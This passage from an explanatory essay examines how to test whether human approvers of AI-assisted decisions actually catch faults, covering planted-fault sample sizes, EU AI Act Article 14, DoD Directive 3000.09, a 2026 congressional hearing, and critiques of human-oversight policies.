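A test that requires catching all 29 faults is also hard to pass. An approver who misses only 5% of faults will pass it just 23% of the time. Failing therefore doesn't show that her miss rate is above 10%, and a larger test that allows some misses would be fairer.

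Each question the test is meant to answer needs its own 29 faults. If the water company wants to measure detection, only visible faults count, so at 50% coverage it has to plant about 58 faults to get 29 visible ones. To make the same claim about each kind of fault, it needs 29 of each. Catching all of ten out-of-date requests, for example, only rules out a miss rate above 26%. If 29 engineers each receive one fault, the result describes the group and could hide one engineer who misses every fault.

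Comparing individuals takes more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. It took about 100 projections per screener to reach 0.7, a common minimum for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

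*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If 100 threat image projections give a reliability of 0.7, 200 give 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) similarly recommend pooling data and using a large library of representative threats.

Airports can gather this much data because screeners see so many bags. In Buser's study, 2.9% of bags had a projection, and at that rate a screener meets 29 projections in 1,000 bags. An engineer who is asked to approve ten closures a day, one in 20 of them a test, would need 58 working days to see 29 tests. The company could finish sooner by planting more tests, but the extra unsafe requests might make her more alert than usual. An organisation that handles only a few serious requests a year can't collect 29 test results from live work, so it has to rely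 on exercises.

No sample size makes up for unrealistic faults. A perfect score on 29 obvious ones shows that the approver catches obvious faults.

### Figures that cannot replace a test

Approval counts change too little to reveal whether an approver has become better or worse at catching unsafe requests. If 1% of requests are unsafe and she goes from catching 90% of them to catching 30%, her overall approval rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points. A slight change in the mix of legitimate requests could easily hide that.

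A missing click in the log is stronger evidence than a recorded one. An approver who never opened the map can't have checked it there, but one who did open it may still have overlooked its date, as pilots and students in experiments overlooked instruments in front of them. Managers who reward approvers for opening records will also get more clicks, whether or not anyone reads them.

An approver's general confidence is also a poor guide to her miss rate, as Dissanayake's experiment with agents' code showed. Her doubts about a particular request still deserve attention.

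### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 covers AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and biometric identification. Their makers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
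- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

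These duties have not started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, and an ordinary programming agent would not normally count as high-risk.

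An organisation could comply with the wording of Article 14 and still have a weak approval step. Making Skitka's students aware of automation bias helped them reject some wrong advice but didn't help them notice problems the aid had missed. Two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same database photograph may both accept a lookalike. The requirement to check "separately" should at least rule out the primed checks that Westbrook observed among nurses, but the officers would still need another source, such as the person's identity document, to catch an error that the images don't reveal.

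### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for data sources that relevant staff can audit. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

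The present version took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year. Military Times still cited the 2023 text in its report on a congressional hearing that month, so that version appears to be current. Anyone who has to comply should check whether it has been replaced.

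The directive doesn't say which level of judgment is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 American diplomats described it as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack can't deliberate as long as planners who choose a building weeks ahead. But without a definition for each situation, nobody can show that a particular weapon doesn't meet the requirement.

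The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot either. It doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. People can exercise their judgment when they authorise force, before they deploy the weapon. That judgment may depend on assumptions made much earlier, as when Patriot's programmers chose criteria that a Tornado jet coming in to land could meet.

The directive does not cover many approvals, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A program that only helps officers draw up a target list therefore seems exempt, even though a false entry on the list can lead to as many deaths as a faulty weapon. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive covers AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, and the update should address them.

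Pentagon doctrine may also move away from approval by a person. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on revised targeting principles from April 2026, which describe a possible future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts may be right, because the official was describing present practice.

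Evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines is thin. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common these gaps are.

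### The hearing of September 2026

At the hearing before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress, witnesses argued that a person's approval may not amount to control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge a system's recommendation. She wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt a system and investigators can trace its decisions.

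The commission opened with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story is a good argument for human judgment, but Ellison's judgment relied on seeing the man's face. An approver who had received only the words "two men firing a machine gun from a car" would have had much less reason to refuse permission to shoot.

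Other witnesses said little is known about the results of AI-assisted strikes. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon checks the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for reviews of whether AI systems had identified the right targets. Such reviews would be hard to carry out at present. In May the inspector general found that the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved.

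### Can human oversight make matters worse?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies do harm by giving a false sense of security. An agency can answer doubts about a faulty algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, even if that official seldom catches its mistakes. The requirement can therefore legitimise a system that the agency should have rejected.

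Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

One reply is that people's ability to oversee a system depends on its design. Hossain's volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests with the consequence screen than with a bare prompt. A person who knows something the algorithm doesn't may also add a lot. Both points weaken a general claim that oversight fails, but the first supports Green's demand for evidence, because only a test could show how much the screen helped.

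An agency might also object that Green's standard is unfair, since governments seldom demand such evidence for decisions that people make alone. People make serious mistakes without AI, as the planners who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did. A fair test would therefore compare the person alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. If the algorithm with a weak approver makes fewer serious mistakes than the officials it replaced, adopting it may be right, but the agency should not present the approver as the safeguard.

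Military officers also object that careful oversight takes too long in a fast war. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. He argues that they should redesign it, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgments to leave to people. His proposal is compatible with Green's view if someone tests the new arrangement before relying on it.

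Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice for that situation and gave them confusing signals.

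An approver can easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system's failures, because her name is on the decision. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that a Pentagon official told CNN that operators and their commanders, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. That is a sound legal principle, since nobody can punish software, but it barely addresses the responsibility of the people who supplied the data, designed the screen or set the number of requests per hour.

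There is still good reason to hold an approver responsible. If nobody is, each person can blame someone else, as the people behind an outdated target record might. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. That standard protects an approver who could not have known of a fault but still allows blame for one who ignored a clear warning.

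The military cases also suggest that the opposite of Elish's problem, where hardly anyone is blamed, is common. In the *Vincennes*, Patriot and Kabul cases, investigators put little blame on the people nearest to the mistake and blamed almost no one else. Part of the difference may be that these investigators mostly worked for the armed forces they were judging, while much of Elish's evidence comes from press coverage and public inquiries. Tracing each failure to the report or the approver helps with both problems because it shows who could have prevented the mistake.

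### Evidence that a duty has been met

A certificate or a signature can show that an organisation followed a procedure. To show that the procedure works, it needs results.

| Duty | Evidence of the procedure | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | A training certificate | Approvers reject most planted wrong recommendations and still accept most right ones |
| Power to override | A stop button | In unannounced trials, the button stops the action in time, and managers uphold justified refusals |
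| Two people verify an identification | Two signatures | Pairs who can't see each other's answers reject planted false matches |
| Appropriate human judgment over force | A commander's signature | In exercises with realistic time pressure, commanders find planted faults in target files and refuse those strikes |

The organisation should publish or hand over the two approval rates, the number of planted faults, the coverage and the workload during the test. Someone who doesn't answer to the managers of the approval step should choose the faults, because those managers have a reason to choose easy ones. The organisation should test again after a new AI model, a redesigned screen or a doubling of requests, because any of these can change coverage or detection.

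Neither Article 14 nor Directive 3000.09 sets a maximum unsafe approval rate. An organisation has to choose its own limit, and it should do so before the test and justify the limit by the harm an unsafe approval could cause. A rate of 10% might be acceptable for shutting off water mains if the valve can be reopened quickly, but not for air strikes. A regulator or court may still demand more than a good test score, since both rules also set requirements for design and training.

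Green's criticism can also apply to the test, because a good score may legitimise a system that fails in ways the testers didn't anticipate. Planted faults also test only the factual part of an approval. In British targeting doctrine, as Summers describes it, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Testers can't use planted faults to check the policy adviser's judgement, because people may reasonably disagree about whether a strike is wise.

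Test designers can best guard against faults they haven't imagined by comparing the faults they plant with those that led to real accidents and near misses. After Minab, for example, a test of target approvals should include a building whose use has changed since its last database entry, with the correction recorded only in a separate system.
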